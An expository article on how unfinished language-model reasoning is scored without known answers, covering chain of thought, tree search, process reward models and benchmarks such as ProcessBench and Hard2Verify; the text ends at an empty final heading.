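# Judging unfinished reasoning when the answer is unknown: language-model evaluators, voting, human raters and task-specific heuristics

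## What does it mean to score a solution that is not finished?

Scoring a partial solution means estimating how good the reasoning is before it reaches an answer. This is needed when a large language model, a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment, works through a problem in several steps and could continue in more than one way. The choice between continuations has to be made before anyone knows which ones will lead to a right answer. Chess programming has long involved a similar problem, since a program cannot play every line out to checkmate and instead scores positions in the middle of the game. But it is often less clear what makes a half-written solution good, because it is a stretch of text rather than a precise position governed by fixed rules.

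### Reasoning written out in steps

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, computing each token from all the text before it. Early large models that went straight from a question to its answer often failed on arithmetic that needed more than one operation. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) showed that the same models did far better when they wrote out their working first. The paper called this working a chain of thought, meaning a series of intermediate steps in ordinary language that leads to the final answer. The models needed no retraining to do this. The prompt (the text the model receives) contained a handful of worked examples, usually eight, and the model continued in the same manner.

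In one of their questions, a cafeteria had 23 apples, used 20 for lunch and bought 6 more. The model output 27 when the example in the prompt showed only an answer. When the example also showed the working, the model produced the steps 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, then the answer 9.

On GSM8K, a collection of math word problems, writing out a chain of thought more than doubled accuracy for the largest models in the GPT and PaLM families. Two control experiments make it likely that the written steps caused the improvement. In one, the model printed a row of dots instead of the working. In the other, it gave the answer before the reasoning. In both, accuracy was about the same as without a chain of thought. So the text a model has already written affects what it gets right later, which is one reason a bad early step matters. Since OpenAI released a preview of its o1 model in September 2024, developers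 have also trained models to write long chains of thought without any examples, and to go back over earlier steps.

A thought is one intermediate step of such reasoning, written out as text. It can be as short as an equation or as long as a paragraph describing a plan. Sharon (2026), in *Tree of Thoughts as a Classical Heuristic Search Problem*, defines it as a run of tokens that ends at some stopping point, such as a line break or a length limit, and notes that where to divide the text is partly a matter of choice. In a puzzle about stacking blocks, one thought might be a single move or a whole series of moves. Shorter thoughts give more chances to correct the reasoning, but there are more of them to score.

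A partial solution, or state, is the problem together with all the thoughts written so far, before a final answer exists. Sharon keeps the whole sequence, rather than just the latest position as one could in chess, because the model needs that text to write the next thought and the sequence already determines the position it leads to.

The outcome is whether the finished solution is right, judged by a reference answer or a reliable check. It is a rather coarse summary of the reasoning that came before. In the 2022 paper, Wei and colleagues read 50 solutions in which a model had reached the right answer, and found two that had got there by coincidence, through faulty reasoning. They also read 50 solutions with wrong answers. In 46 percent of those, the reasoning was right apart from a minor slip, such as a calculation error or a missing step.

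### The Game of 24

In the Game of 24, for example, the player gets four numbers and has to make 24 from them with addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, using each number exactly once. For 4, 9, 10 and 13, one solution is (10 − 4) × (13 − 9).

The natural thought here is one equation that replaces two of the numbers with their result, so a complete solution takes three thoughts. Suppose a solver has 4, 9, 10 and 13 and begins with 13 − 9 = 4, which leaves 4, 4 and 10. Then 10 − 4 = 6 leaves 4 and 6, and 4 × 6 = 24. If the solver begins with 4 + 9 = 13 instead, it is left with 10, 13 and 13, which cannot be combined to make 24. The attempt has failed after one step, although the addition is correct and the solver can write two more equations before finding out.

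Nothing in the rules announces this. Both openings are true statements of arithmetic, and both leave three numbers of ordinary size. The solver has to choose between them without being told which one is dead. (A short program can settle the matter by trying everything, but most problems that people give to language models do not come with such a program.)

The puzzle also has few possible first steps. Four numbers form six pairs, and each pair allows six results if subtraction and division count in both directions, which makes 36. For free text, Sharon puts the number of possible next thoughts at roughly the size of the model's vocabulary raised to the power of the thought's length in tokens. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a thought of ten tokens, that is about 10<sup>47</sup>. Nearly all of those would be gibberish, but the sensible ones are still far too many to try, so a solver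 can look at only a small sample.

### Searching over partial solutions

A solver that writes one chain of thought from start to finish can recover from 4 + 9 = 13 only if it detects the problem and starts again. A solver can instead search by proposing several possible next thoughts, scoring the resulting partial solutions, and keeping some of them to extend. It can prune a partial solution, which means dropping it for good, or backtrack, which means returning to an earlier one and trying a different continuation. The possible solutions form a tree, with the original problem at the root and a fork wherever the solver considered more than one next step. Tree of Thoughts, a 2023 framework, runs this loop using a language model both to propose thoughts and to score partial solutions. Its first test tasks included the Game of 24.

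Sharon's account of the framework separates the evaluator from the goal test, which some earlier work had treated as one. An evaluator is anything that scores or ranks partial solutions, and its score is an estimate. The goal test checks whether a finished solution is correct. In the Game of 24, it checks that the expression equals 24 and uses each number once. An evaluator has to score a partial solution that leaves 10, 13 and 13, before there is a full expression to compute.

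The proposals matter too, because an evaluator can only choose among the steps it is given. A program can sample the model several times independently, or it can ask for a list of, say, five different next steps in one reply. Asking for a list is convenient, but according to Sharon it often yields less varied ideas, because models tend to fall back on a few likely lines of reasoning.

What happens after scoring depends on the search algorithm. Three of them recur in this field.

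Breadth-first search works level by level, examining all the first steps before any second steps. Since the levels grow quickly, a practical version keeps only a fixed number of the best-scoring partial solutions at each level, called the beam, and permanently discards the rest.

Depth-first search follows one line of reasoning until that line finishes or reaches a partial solution that scores too low. The search then backtracks to the last fork and tries the next option.

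Monte Carlo tree search, which Rémi Coulom introduced for computer Go in 2006, repeatedly picks a branch, extends it, plays it out to an ending and credits the result to every step on the path. It balances choosing branches with good average results against trying branches it has rarely explored.

Pruning limits how many partial solutions a search has to keep. A beam search that keeps five at each of three levels retains 15 in all. A search that kept five continuations of every partial solution would have 125 on the third level alone, and the count would multiply by five with each further step. But a beam search never returns to a partial solution it has dropped, so if the evaluator wrongly gives 4, 4 and 10 a low score, the search loses that route to 24.

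In this puzzle, a solver may be able to recover from the mistake. A solver can begin with 10 − 4 = 6, which leaves 6, 9 and 13, and then write 13 − 9 = 4, which leaves 4 and 6 just as before. Two different sequences of thoughts lead to the same position. Many formal problems have such alternative routes, but a search program can exploit them only if it recognizes that two different texts describe the same position.

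Monte Carlo tree search relies less on any single judgment because it builds its estimates from many finished solutions, but it still needs a way to grade them. The survey *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists systems that do this by running the finished program, taking a majority vote or asking a language model.

### What the scores are for, and where they come from

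Besides steering a search, a score can be used to select among finished attempts. In best-of-N selection, a model writes N complete solutions from scratch and the solver keeps the one that an evaluator scores highest. The evaluator still has to judge these solutions without knowing whether they are correct, and it may do this by scoring each step and combining the scores.

Scores can also be used to train a model. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to do this. One is to have a model write solutions and train only on those that score well. The other is reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts and a training algorithm adjusts it to make high-scoring kinds of attempt more likely.

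Scores have longer-lasting effects in training than in their other uses. According to the 2026 survey by Wei and colleagues, a score in a search guides the work on one problem and leaves the model unchanged, whereas in reinforcement learning it changes the model's parameters and so its behavior on later problems. Consistent scoring mistakes in training can therefore teach the model a lasting error, while a mistaken score in a search can spoil one answer. Developers can also combine the two uses by training a model on good solutions that a search has found.

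The scores themselves can come from four kinds of evaluator:

- A language model can give the score, either because a prompt asks it to score, label or compare pieces of text (LLM-as-a-judge) or because developers have trained it to score every step of a solution (a process reward model, or PRM).
- A vote draws many samples from a model and treats agreement among them as a sign of quality, as in self-consistency, which takes the most frequent final answer from several complete solutions.
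- Human raters read the reasoning and mark the steps they find good or bad.
- A task-specific heuristic is a score that a program computes from the rules of one task, such as an exact test of whether the remaining numbers can still make 24.

Language-model evaluators, voting and human raters can in principle be applied to almost any problem that can be put into words. A task-specific heuristic works for only one task, and somebody has to know the task's rules well enough to program the heuristic.

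### Two ways for an outcome to be missing

In the Game of 24, nobody can look up whether 10, 13 and 13 is a good position, but anyone can check a finished expression. Much programming is similar. There may be no test for half a function, but unit tests (small programs that run the code and compare its results with the expected ones) can check the whole. For a plan that moves objects, a simulator can carry out the moves and check whether they end in the right arrangement. In all these cases, the check covers only the finished solution, not the intermediate steps. Liu and colleagues describe the same limits when they discuss automatic checks as a training signal. Such checks give a clear pass or fail, but they usually require problems with known answers, and many of them assess only the end of the solution, which gives little guidance about the steps.

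A program that plays the Game of 24 can check its own finished expressions as often as it likes. With a typical set of math problems, only the researchers can check the answers, because the solver does not have the answer key. Sharon identifies several systems of this kind, in which the researchers judged correctness against a reference answer that the search could not have consulted. They can use the key to measure afterwards how well an evaluator did. A solver working on a new problem has no key, so it may have ten finished solutions with different answers and no way to tell which is right.

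Other work cannot be checked even when it is finished. No program can establish that an essay is good, and competent readers will disagree about it. Evidence about a research plan arrives only if somebody carries it out, so the plans that nobody chose never get a result. A forecast will eventually have a definite outcome, but a person comparing two half-finished lines of argument about next year's election needs a score now.

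Pruning 10, 13 and 13 from a search loses nothing, because those numbers cannot lead to a solution. In this second situation, a search that prunes one essay plan in favor of another is only following a ranking, and the discarded plan might have made the better essay. Sharon makes this point about a creative-writing system in which a language model both scored the plans and judged the finished text. Neither task had a formal criterion, so the final judgment had no firmer basis than the earlier scores.

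Search seems to help more when solutions can be checked reliably. According to the 2026 survey by Wei and colleagues, studies of Monte Carlo tree search in mathematics and programming, where reliable checks are common, routinely report gains of 10 to 40 percent over greedy decoding, in which the model takes the most likely token each time. For open-ended writing without a check, they find that search typically adds little to a strong baseline. They also warn that reported gains are hard to compare across papers, because the figures mix the effect of search with differences in model size and in the amount of computation used for scoring.

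Many tasks fall partly into both situations. For instance, unit tests can show that a program returns the right values, but not whether the next programmer will be able to read it.

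## Why is an unfinished solution hard to score?

A score for a partial solution can measure whether the work so far is correct or whether it is likely to lead to a correct answer. Evaluators often give one number for both, which is hard to interpret because a partial solution can do well on one and badly on the other.

A step in an unfinished solution is valid if it is true and follows from what comes before it. A reader, and sometimes a program, can judge this without knowing the final answer. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) recommends mechanical checks wherever possible, such as recomputing the arithmetic or running a proof checker, over judging whether the text sounds plausible.

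Promise concerns the future. It is the probability that a given solver, continuing from a partial solution s, reaches a right answer:

V(s) = P(success | s, solver)

*Know What You Don't Know* (Park, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) calls this the success probability. *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* (Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) calls it the potential, and measures it by having a model finish the same partial solution 128 times and counting the right answers. On a new problem with no answer key, an evaluator can only predict the count.

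Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* that a process reward model should judge the current step, whereas a value model predicts future success. Developers have often trained process reward models on data about future success.

### Valid steps that lead nowhere, and wrong steps that do no harm

In the Game of 24, the opening 4 + 9 = 13 is valid arithmetic, but a solver that makes this move and cannot go back has no chance of reaching 24.

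Outside such puzzles, a valid step rarely makes a solution impossible, but it can make success less likely. Bachmann and colleagues followed a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters through a competition problem about the dimensions of a box. The model applied a standard inequality to find a minimum. The inequality was true, but the bound it gave was too low to be the answer, and the model's chance of success dropped sharply. In this run, the model did not use the result, worked out that two sides of the box had to be equal, and recovered.

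A wrong step can also have high promise. Suppose a train leaves at 9:40 and the journey takes 2 hours and 35 minutes. A solver writes that two hours later it is 11:40, and that another 35 minutes makes it 12:05. The second step is wrong, but a solver that usually rechecks its sums may then write that 20 minutes bring the train to noon and the other 15 to 12:15. If r is the chance that the solver repairs the mistake and q is the chance that it then finishes correctly, the promise of the wrong step is about r × q. With q at 0.8, the promise is 0.72 for a solver that repairs nine such mistakes in ten, and 0.08 for one that repairs one in ten.

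A solution can reach the right answer through wrong steps that are never corrected. Xiao and Zhu (2026), in *Foundations of Large Language Models*, give a solution to 2x + 4 = 10 in which x must be half of 10, which is 5, but 5 − 2 = 3, so x = 3. They call the steps completely flawed. That is perhaps a little harsh, since halving both sides gives x + 2 = 5 and subtracting 2 then gives x = 3, but the written solution does include the false claim that x is 5.

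Solutions that reach the right answer to a hard problem often contain errors. *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (Lee and Hockenmaier, 2025) cites a study of Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad-level problems, in which 51.8 percent of the solutions with right answers contained an error.

Whether to score an unfinished solution on its promise or on the validity of its steps depends on the use. A search that only needs the final answer should follow promise, meaning how likely the solution is to reach the right answer. A student who reads the solution needs valid steps. So does anyone who relies on an AI agent that acts while it reasons, because the agent may wrongly delete a file before it reaches the right answer.

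### The same partial solution, continued by someone else

How promising a partial solution is depends partly on which solver will finish it. Suppose one partial solution has reduced a counting problem to adding up 40 cases, and another has reduced it to an equation that needs an unusual substitution. A weaker solver that adds reliably but rarely finds the substitution might complete the first solution 80 percent of the time and the second 10 percent of the time. A stronger solver might complete them 85 and 95 percent of the time. The weaker solver should therefore keep the first and the stronger solver the second, so an evaluator that doesn't know which solver will continue can't choose correctly for both.

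It is also hard to guess which steps a particular model will find difficult. In another problem that Bachmann and colleagues studied, a woman walks nine kilometers and stops at a coffee shop, and the solver must find her walking speed and the length of the stop from two timed walks. A small Qwen2.5 model set up the equations and solved them for the speed, which most people would consider the hard part, but the promise of its solution rose only slightly. The model tended to fail when it put the speed back into an equation to find the length of the stop, a step that a person could have finished easily.

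Good partial work can help a weaker solver greatly. Bachmann and colleagues gave a model with 0.6 billion parameters the opening of solutions by much larger models, and as little as 20 percent of the text let it answer questions it had previously failed. The benefit also depends on whether the solver can keep reasoning. *Reasoning that Travels* (2026) compared models that could continue reasoning from a partial solution with models that had to answer immediately. On competition mathematics and logic puzzles, the second group did poorly until they received most of the text.

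Monte Carlo estimation scores a step by sampling completions, so the score depends on the model that writes them. *Beyond the First Error* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2025) labeled each step of 1,000 solutions right or wrong twice, using completions from a different model each time. The two sets of labels matched for only 79 percent of the steps, and they matched less often in longer solutions.

An experiment by Park and colleagues shows what can go wrong when an evaluator doesn't account for the solver. They used a PRM's estimate of success, based on the problem alone, to decide how many attempts a model should get, up to 64, to have a 99 percent chance of at least one right answer. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, that takes log(0.01) / log(1 − p) attempts, which is 7 when p is 0.5 and 44 when p is 0.1.

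On MATH500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, the PRM's scores led to about one attempt per problem for all six models. The PRM's input was the same problem each time, so its scores could hardly have differed between models. The weakest, a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, got 23 percent right, compared with 48 percent when it had all 64 attempts and the PRM picked the best. Park and colleagues then adjusted the PRM to each model's success rates. After that, the Llama model received about 41 attempts on average and got 46 percent right, while a much stronger Qwen model received about 15.

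Before the adjustment, the PRM's estimates for partial solutions on MATH500 were off by an average of 28 percentage points for the small Llama model and 10 for the strong Qwen model, mostly because they were too high. *Distributional Process Reward Models* (2026) also reports that unadjusted PRMs typically overestimate success. Park and colleagues say the problem is worst for weaker models and harder problems. Their figures support the claim about harder problems for most models, but the claim about weaker models doesn't always hold. On the harder AIME competition set, the PRM's largest error, 51 points, was for the model with the highest success rate of the six.

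Estimates that are uniformly too high don't matter if the solver only has to rank its own partial solutions, because the error doesn't change their order.

### After the first mistake

Validity does not depend on who continues, but it has a problem of its own. Suppose two shirts cost $40 each, the shop takes 25 percent off, and shipping is $5. A solver writes:

1. Two shirts cost $80.
2. 25 percent of 80 is 25.
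3. 80 − 25 = 55, so the shirts cost $55 after the discount.
4. With shipping, the total is $60.

Step 2 is wrong because 25 percent of 80 is 20. The subtraction and addition in steps 3 and 4 are correct, and each step follows from the one before, but both resulting prices are wrong. One careful rater could mark these steps right and another could mark them wrong.

Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, therefore label prefixes instead of individual steps. A prefix is the problem plus everything up to step t. Its label is 0 if it contains no error and 1 if it contains at least one, so the labels for the shirts are 0, 1, 1, 1. Adding more text to a flawed prefix cannot remove the flaw, so the label never goes back to 0. (This assumes that the solver does not correct itself.)

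Ten steps that can each be right or wrong allow 1,024 patterns of labels. Prefix labels reduce this to 11, because they depend only on which step contains the first error, if any does. An evaluator therefore only has to find the first error. Zhang and colleagues applied the same logic to their training data, deleting every step after the first one labeled wrong.

The label, however, does not show how serious the error is. A slip in the shipping cost and a misreading of the whole problem both get a 1.

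Somebody still has to read the steps to find the first error. Jia and colleagues tried to avoid this by training a PRM on final answers alone, treating a solution as flawed exactly when its answer is wrong. This is a reasonable approximation on easy problems, but the olympiad figure above suggests it would often fail on hard ones.

They also ran into a more basic difficulty, which is that the last prefix is the whole solution, so a model can predict the outcome from it and ignore the others. They first used the highest error score among the prefixes as the score for the whole solution. The PRM soon gave meaningful scores only at the final step, which made it useless for unfinished work. They then replaced the maximum with a weighted average in which every prefix keeps some influence.

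### How much text should count as one step?

Scoring an unfinished solution step by step depends on where one step ends and the next begins. Splitting at blank lines is common and easy, but Yang and colleagues object that in long reasoning it breaks up connected ideas and produces many fragments. An evaluator has little to judge in a line such as "let me think about this again", which is neither true nor false, or "let x be the number of apples", which commits the solver to almost nothing.

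A low score on a long step does not show which part to fix. If a step contains ten equations and the first error is in the seventh, a solver that discards the whole step also loses six correct equations.

This adds up quickly. Suppose a solution needs 20 lines, each line is right 90 percent of the time, and a perfect checker makes the solver rewrite any step that contains an error.

| Lines per step | Lines written, on average | Checks, on average |
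|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22 | 22 |
| 5 | 34 | 7 |
| 20 | 165 | 8 |

Checking only at the end is the worst option here. Of the other two, checking every five lines takes less total work if one check takes more than about three quarters of the work of writing a line. *Rethinking Optimal Verification Granularity for Compute-Efficient Test-Time Scaling* (2025) makes the general point with a similar toy model, in which the expected number of attempts grows exponentially with the distance between checks.

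A fixed budget imposes another trade-off, because money spent on checking cannot pay for more attempts. *Granularity-Regulated Adaptive Computational Efficiency for Optimal Verification in Test-Time Scaling* (2026) writes the number of attempts as

N = C / (C<sub>gen</sub> + c<sub>0</sub> + c<sub>1</sub>g)

where C is the budget, C<sub>gen</sub> is the cost of writing one solution, and c<sub>0</sub> and c<sub>1</sub> set the cost of checking. The value of g runs from 0, for a single check at the end, to 1, for a check after every step. The model assumes that finer checking is never less accurate. That seems doubtful once the steps become too short to judge.

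There is little evidence on where best to cut. Yang and colleagues compared cutting at blank lines with cutting at words that signal a change of mind, using four PRMs on the 30 problems of AIME 2024. The choice changed the result by one problem for three of the PRMs and made no difference for the fourth.

### Reasoning that corrects itself

First-error labels suit a solver that never revisits earlier steps. Reasoning models such as o1 do revisit them, so a solution can contain a wrong step, then a correction, then ten good steps. An evaluator that stops at the first error misses the correction and the good steps after it.

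Yang and colleagues propose two rules for this case. Under error propagation, a step that builds on an earlier mistake counts as wrong, even if its own arithmetic is correct. Under error cessation, a step counts as right if it corrects the mistake or starts a new, error-free approach. In the shirt problem, steps 3 and 4 would be wrong, and a fifth step that replaced 25 with 20 would be right.

They also tested three existing PRMs on two sets of solutions, all with correct final answers. Solutions in one set had no errors, while those in the other had errors that the solver later corrected. The PRMs had to decide whether each solution was correct. The best PRM accepted 98 percent of the error-free solutions and 88 percent of the corrected ones. The second accepted 93 and 59 percent, and the third accepted 79 and 27 percent.

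Part of this drop comes from differing definitions of the task. If a PRM has learned to look for the first error, it is correct by that standard to flag any solution that contains one. But a search that used such a PRM to choose partial solutions would discard many in which the error had already been corrected.

Sampled completions go wrong in the other direction. If a solver notices the 12:05 mistake in every completion, all of them end at 12:15 and the wrong step gets a perfect score. Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, describe both this problem and the reverse, in which a right step scores badly because the solver fails later. They had a language model look for completions that reached the right answer by revising the step being scored, and counted those as failures. For one Qwen model, this raised the labels' agreement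 with human labels from 61 to 71 percent. The original high score was correct as an estimate of promise, since the solver was likely to succeed, and it misleads only people who read it as a sign that the step is valid.

Models may repair their mistakes less often than their long solutions suggest. *First Try Matters* (2025) examined what reasoning models write after they reach a first candidate answer, and found that they mostly confirm it. Training on examples with more of this reflection improved accuracy, but mainly because the first answer was right more often. These results don't show how often a model fixes a mistake before it reaches an answer, but they are a reason to measure the repair rate before relying on it.

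Even solutions that succeed often have a temporary setback. Bachmann and colleagues found that, among solutions that reached the right answer, promise dropped sharply along the way in 18 and 41 percent for two reasoning models. The shares were 33 and 40 percent for two Llama models without that kind of training, so these drops are not limited to reasoning models. A search that pruned at the first sharp drop would have lost all the successful solutions that had one.

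### Work without a single right answer

For an essay or a policy memo, there may be no right answer for promise to refer to, and validity covers only part of what makes a step good. Lee and Hockenmaier sort the criteria that researchers use into four groups:

- Groundedness is whether a step is true to the question and to any documents supplied with it.
- Validity is whether a step is free of errors and follows from earlier ones.
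- Coherence is whether the earlier steps have supplied what the reader needs in order to follow this one.
- Utility is whether a step helps to reach a correct final answer.

Suppose a town closes a street to cars for a trial period, and a model is drafting a memo on whether to keep it closed. According to a report it has, traffic fell from 6,000 to 4,500 cars a day during nearby roadworks, and deliveries were allowed before 10 a.m.

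| Step in the draft | Good on | Bad on |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic fell from 9,000 cars a day to 4,500, so it halved. | Validity: the conclusion follows from the figures | Groundedness: the report has 6,000 |
| Traffic fell during the trial, so the closure caused the fall. | Groundedness: traffic did fall | Validity: the roadworks may have caused it |
| The 10 a.m. rule deals with the shopkeepers' complaint. (The draft has mentioned neither.) | Groundedness: the rule is in the report | Coherence: the reader cannot follow |
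| The trial took place on a street in the town. | Groundedness, validity and coherence | Utility: it does not help anyone decide |

Coherence is partly a matter of taste, because writers always leave out some steps they consider obvious. Lee and Hockenmaier mention the statement "A part of something is present in that something", which one group of researchers marked as a necessary step in an explanation and another as unnecessary.

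Utility is the hardest of the four to apply to open-ended work. The survey interprets it either as belonging to a known correct solution or as raising the probability of a correct answer, and the second interpretation is the same as promise. The memo has neither a known solution nor a correct answer, so an evaluator has to use another criterion, such as whether a council member would find the paragraph helpful, and people will disagree about that. Groundedness is much easier to apply, since anyone can compare the draft with the report.

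An evaluator that is good at one of these judgments may not be good at the others. In the results that Lee and Hockenmaier collected, evaluators that did well on validity also tended to do well on coherence, but performance on validity was only weakly linked to performance on groundedness.

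## How can an evaluator be tested if outcomes are missing?

Researchers usually test an evaluator on problems where someone has already worked out the answers or marked the errors, and assume it will do about as well on new ones. For essays, forecasts and other work without an answer key, they can still check whether its judgments are consistent with one another. This takes much less work, but consistent judgments can still be wrong.

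### Finding errors that people have marked

People can mark the first wrong step in a finished solution, and an evaluator can then be tested on whether it finds the same step. According to *FaithSieve* (2026), an earlier collection called BIG-Bench Mistake introduced this kind of test. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) applied it to 3,400 solutions of math problems. The evaluator gets the problem and a solution in numbered steps, and must return the number of the first wrong step, or −1 if every step is right.

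The problems came from four existing collections, with 400 from GSM8K and 1,000 each from MATH, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. Twelve Qwen and Llama models wrote the solutions. Some models started a new paragraph after every line and others rarely did, so the researchers had another model divide the text into more evenly sized steps. They chose equal numbers of solutions with right and wrong final answers.

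The annotators had doctoral-level training in mathematics and had passed an entrance exam. They still hesitated over the harder problems, so the researchers gave them reference solutions to consult. Three people labeled each solution. If they disagreed, a fourth and, if needed, a fifth joined them until three gave the same label. The researchers dropped the solutions on which no three agreed, about 30 percent of the total. Among the solutions they kept, the first three annotators had agreed on 96 percent of the flawless GSM8K solutions and 48 percent of the flawed Omni-MATH solutions.

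Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the dropped solutions may include particularly hard ones, so ProcessBench is probably somewhat easier than the problems it draws on. Final answers are a poor substitute for the labels. Among solutions with right answers, the share containing an error rose from 3.5 percent on GSM8K to more than half on Omni-MATH.

ProcessBench F1 combines two accuracies: how often the evaluator locates the first error in flawed solutions, and how often it passes flawless ones. Zhang and colleagues give both figures for a PRM trained on human labels. On GSM8K, it located the first error in 53.1 percent of the flawed solutions (110 of 207) and passed 95.3 percent of the flawless ones (184 of 193). The harmonic mean is

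F1 = 2 × 53.1 × 95.3 / (53.1 + 95.3) = 68.2

The ordinary average would be 74.2. The harmonic mean is closer to the lower of the two accuracies, so an evaluator cannot score well by passing everything.

| Evaluator | Errors located (%) | Flawless solutions passed (%) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The PRM above | 53.1 | 95.3 | 68.2 |
| One equally good at both | 68.2 | 68.2 | 68.2 |
| One that passes everything | 0 | 100 | 0 |
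| One that guesses without reading | 14 | 30 | 19 |

The last row assumes an evaluator that passes 30 percent of solutions at random and guesses the position of the first error in the rest, correctly one time in five. That hit rate is realistic, because *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports that position alone can identify at most 19 to 23 percent of first errors on three of the four collections. An F1 of 20 is therefore not evidence that an evaluator has skill.

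### What an F1 score leaves out

The first two evaluators in the table have the same F1 but would behave very differently in a search. The PRM would miss nearly half of the errors but reject few flawless solutions. The balanced evaluator would catch more errors but reject almost a third of the flawless solutions. Which is better depends on whether the search can still succeed after losing a good line of reasoning.

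F1 also combines two failures on flawed solutions that *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (2026) separates. An evaluator can accept the whole solution, or reject it but point at the wrong step. The second mistake does no harm if the solver only discards bad solutions. If the solver instead resumes from the last good step, pointing too early discards sound work and pointing too late keeps the error.

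Tests also differ in what they count as the first error. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) uses the earliest false claim, even if another step contributed more to the wrong answer. *FaithSieve* uses the earliest step that makes a proof unreliable. A false remark that the solver never uses would count under the first definition but probably not under the second.

In ProcessBench, a prompted language model reads the entire solution before it answers. If the final answer is absurd, the model can work backwards to find the error that caused it. It can't do this during a search, when the later steps don't exist yet, so a good ProcessBench score may overstate how well the same model would judge a partial solution.

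### More kinds of error, and harder ones

*PRMBench* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025) records what kind of error a solution contains, which ProcessBench does not. The researchers took correct solutions from PRM800K, a collection in which people had rated each step, and had GPT-4o rewrite them to include a particular kind of flaw. The test has 6,216 cases with 83,456 step labels. Its nine categories include contradictions between steps, missing conditions, circular reasoning and needless repetition. One category contains no flaws and checks whether the evaluator accepts different correct solutions to the same problem. Volunteers examined a tenth of the cases and judged more than 92 percent of the changes correct.

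The main score is

PRMScore = w<sub>1</sub> × F1<sub>neg</sub> + w<sub>2</sub> × F1

where F1<sub>neg</sub> measures how well the evaluator identifies wrong steps, and F1 how well it identifies right ones. Here F1 has its usual statistical meaning, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is not how ProcessBench defines it. Song and colleagues chose the weights to spread the models apart, so a PRMScore means little except in comparison with others. Random guessing gets 50, and people got 83.8.

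The categories can show where an evaluator is weak. One large Qwen PRM scored 73.7 on false statements but 50.4 on redundant steps. The second result may not be a failure, because a redundant step can be valid, and a PRM trained to judge validity should pass it.

Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Hard2Verify*, object that errors planted by a model may not resemble the ones solvers make on their own. They collected 200 solutions that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote to recent olympiad-level problems, most of which ask for a proof or other open-ended answer. Experts labeled all 1,860 steps and found 780 wrong. They marked a step wrong if it built on an earlier mistake or relied on a claim the solution had not properly justified. The labeling took more than 500 hours, or about 16 minutes per step.

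Hard2Verify tests evaluators on labeling every step, judging the whole solution and finding the first error. Its Balanced F1 uses the same formula as ProcessBench F1. A Qwen PRM that scored 78.3 at finding first errors on ProcessBench scored 37.3 on Hard2Verify. Weaker evaluators mostly failed by marking nearly every step as correct.

Chance affects scores more when a test is small. Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026) found in *Reasoning Jury* that GPT-5.4 scored 85.3 at labeling the steps of Hard2Verify with one prompt and 83.9 with another. Such a gap is little evidence by itself that one prompt is better. For comparison, an accuracy of 80 percent on 200 independent cases has a margin of error of five or six points.

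By late 2025, ProcessBench had become too easy as a test of whether an evaluator notices that a solution has an error. In *OPV*, Wu, Kong and colleagues (2025) scored the same judgments at three levels of strictness: naming the exact step, coming within one step of it, or only noticing that the solution has an error. With a majority vote over eight judgments, the open model gpt-oss-120b had accuracies of 84.7, 90.4 and 96.2 percent on ProcessBench, but 57.9, 66.8 and 75.6 percent on OPV-Bench, a set of about 2,200 summarized solutions from stronger models. Wu and colleagues attribute the difference to the age of the ProcessBench solutions, which came from models that did not yet reason at length and made more elementary mistakes.

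Other tests address gaps in first-error labels. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) separates the first fatal error in a proof from earlier errors that the proof can recover from, and gives partial credit for finding some of the errors. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) covers agents that use tools. On the longest quarter of its cases, models labeled steps less accurately, and their accuracy at finding the first error fell even more.

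### Does the evaluator help a solver?

An evaluator might miss many errors and still be useful for choosing among solutions. Researchers can measure how useful it is with best-of-N selection, where the evaluator picks one of N solutions and researchers check that solution against an answer key.

Interpreting the result requires a baseline and a ceiling. The baseline is the accuracy of majority voting, which takes the most frequent final answer among the same N solutions without using an evaluator. The ceiling, called pass@N, is the share of problems for which at least one of the N solutions is right, which is the accuracy a perfect evaluator would reach.

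Suppose eight solutions end in 12, 12, 12, 15, 15, 9, 7 and 30, and the right answer is 15. Majority voting picks 12, which is wrong. Pass@8 counts the problem as solved because 15 appears. The evaluator succeeds only if the solution it ranks highest ends in 15.

Zhang and colleagues ran this test with a Qwen model on seven sets of problems, mostly in mathematics. On average, majority voting got 66.2 percent right and pass@8 was 74.7 percent, so an evaluator could gain at most 8.5 points over voting. Their best PRM reached 69.3 percent, a little over a third of that possible gain. Three PRMs that they had trained earlier scored between 64.4 and 65.5 percent, so majority voting was more accurate than these and took less compute. On GSM8K, majority voting already reached 96.7 percent and pass@8 was 98.1 percent, which left hardly any room to distinguish a good evaluator from a mediocre one.

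One weakness of best-of-N as a test for unfinished work is that every candidate already has an answer. For four of the PRMs that Zhang and colleagues examined, the lowest step score fell on the final step in more than 40 percent of solutions. Evaluators usually combine step scores by multiplying them or taking the minimum, so the lowest score strongly affects which candidate is chosen. A PRM like this may be judging mainly the answer, and would have much less information halfway through a solution.

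The test also checks only the final answer, so an evaluator can lose points for correctly rejecting flawed reasoning that reached a right answer. This is one reason best-of-N and error location may rank evaluators differently.

Another practical test is whether an evaluator's criticism helps a model repair its work. Wang and colleagues had a panel of models flag 877 solutions to AIME 2026 problems, and the solver then tried each one again. It got 71.2 percent right when it was given only the locations of the supposed errors, and 76.2 percent when it was also told what was wrong and how serious it was.

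### Exact labels from a planner

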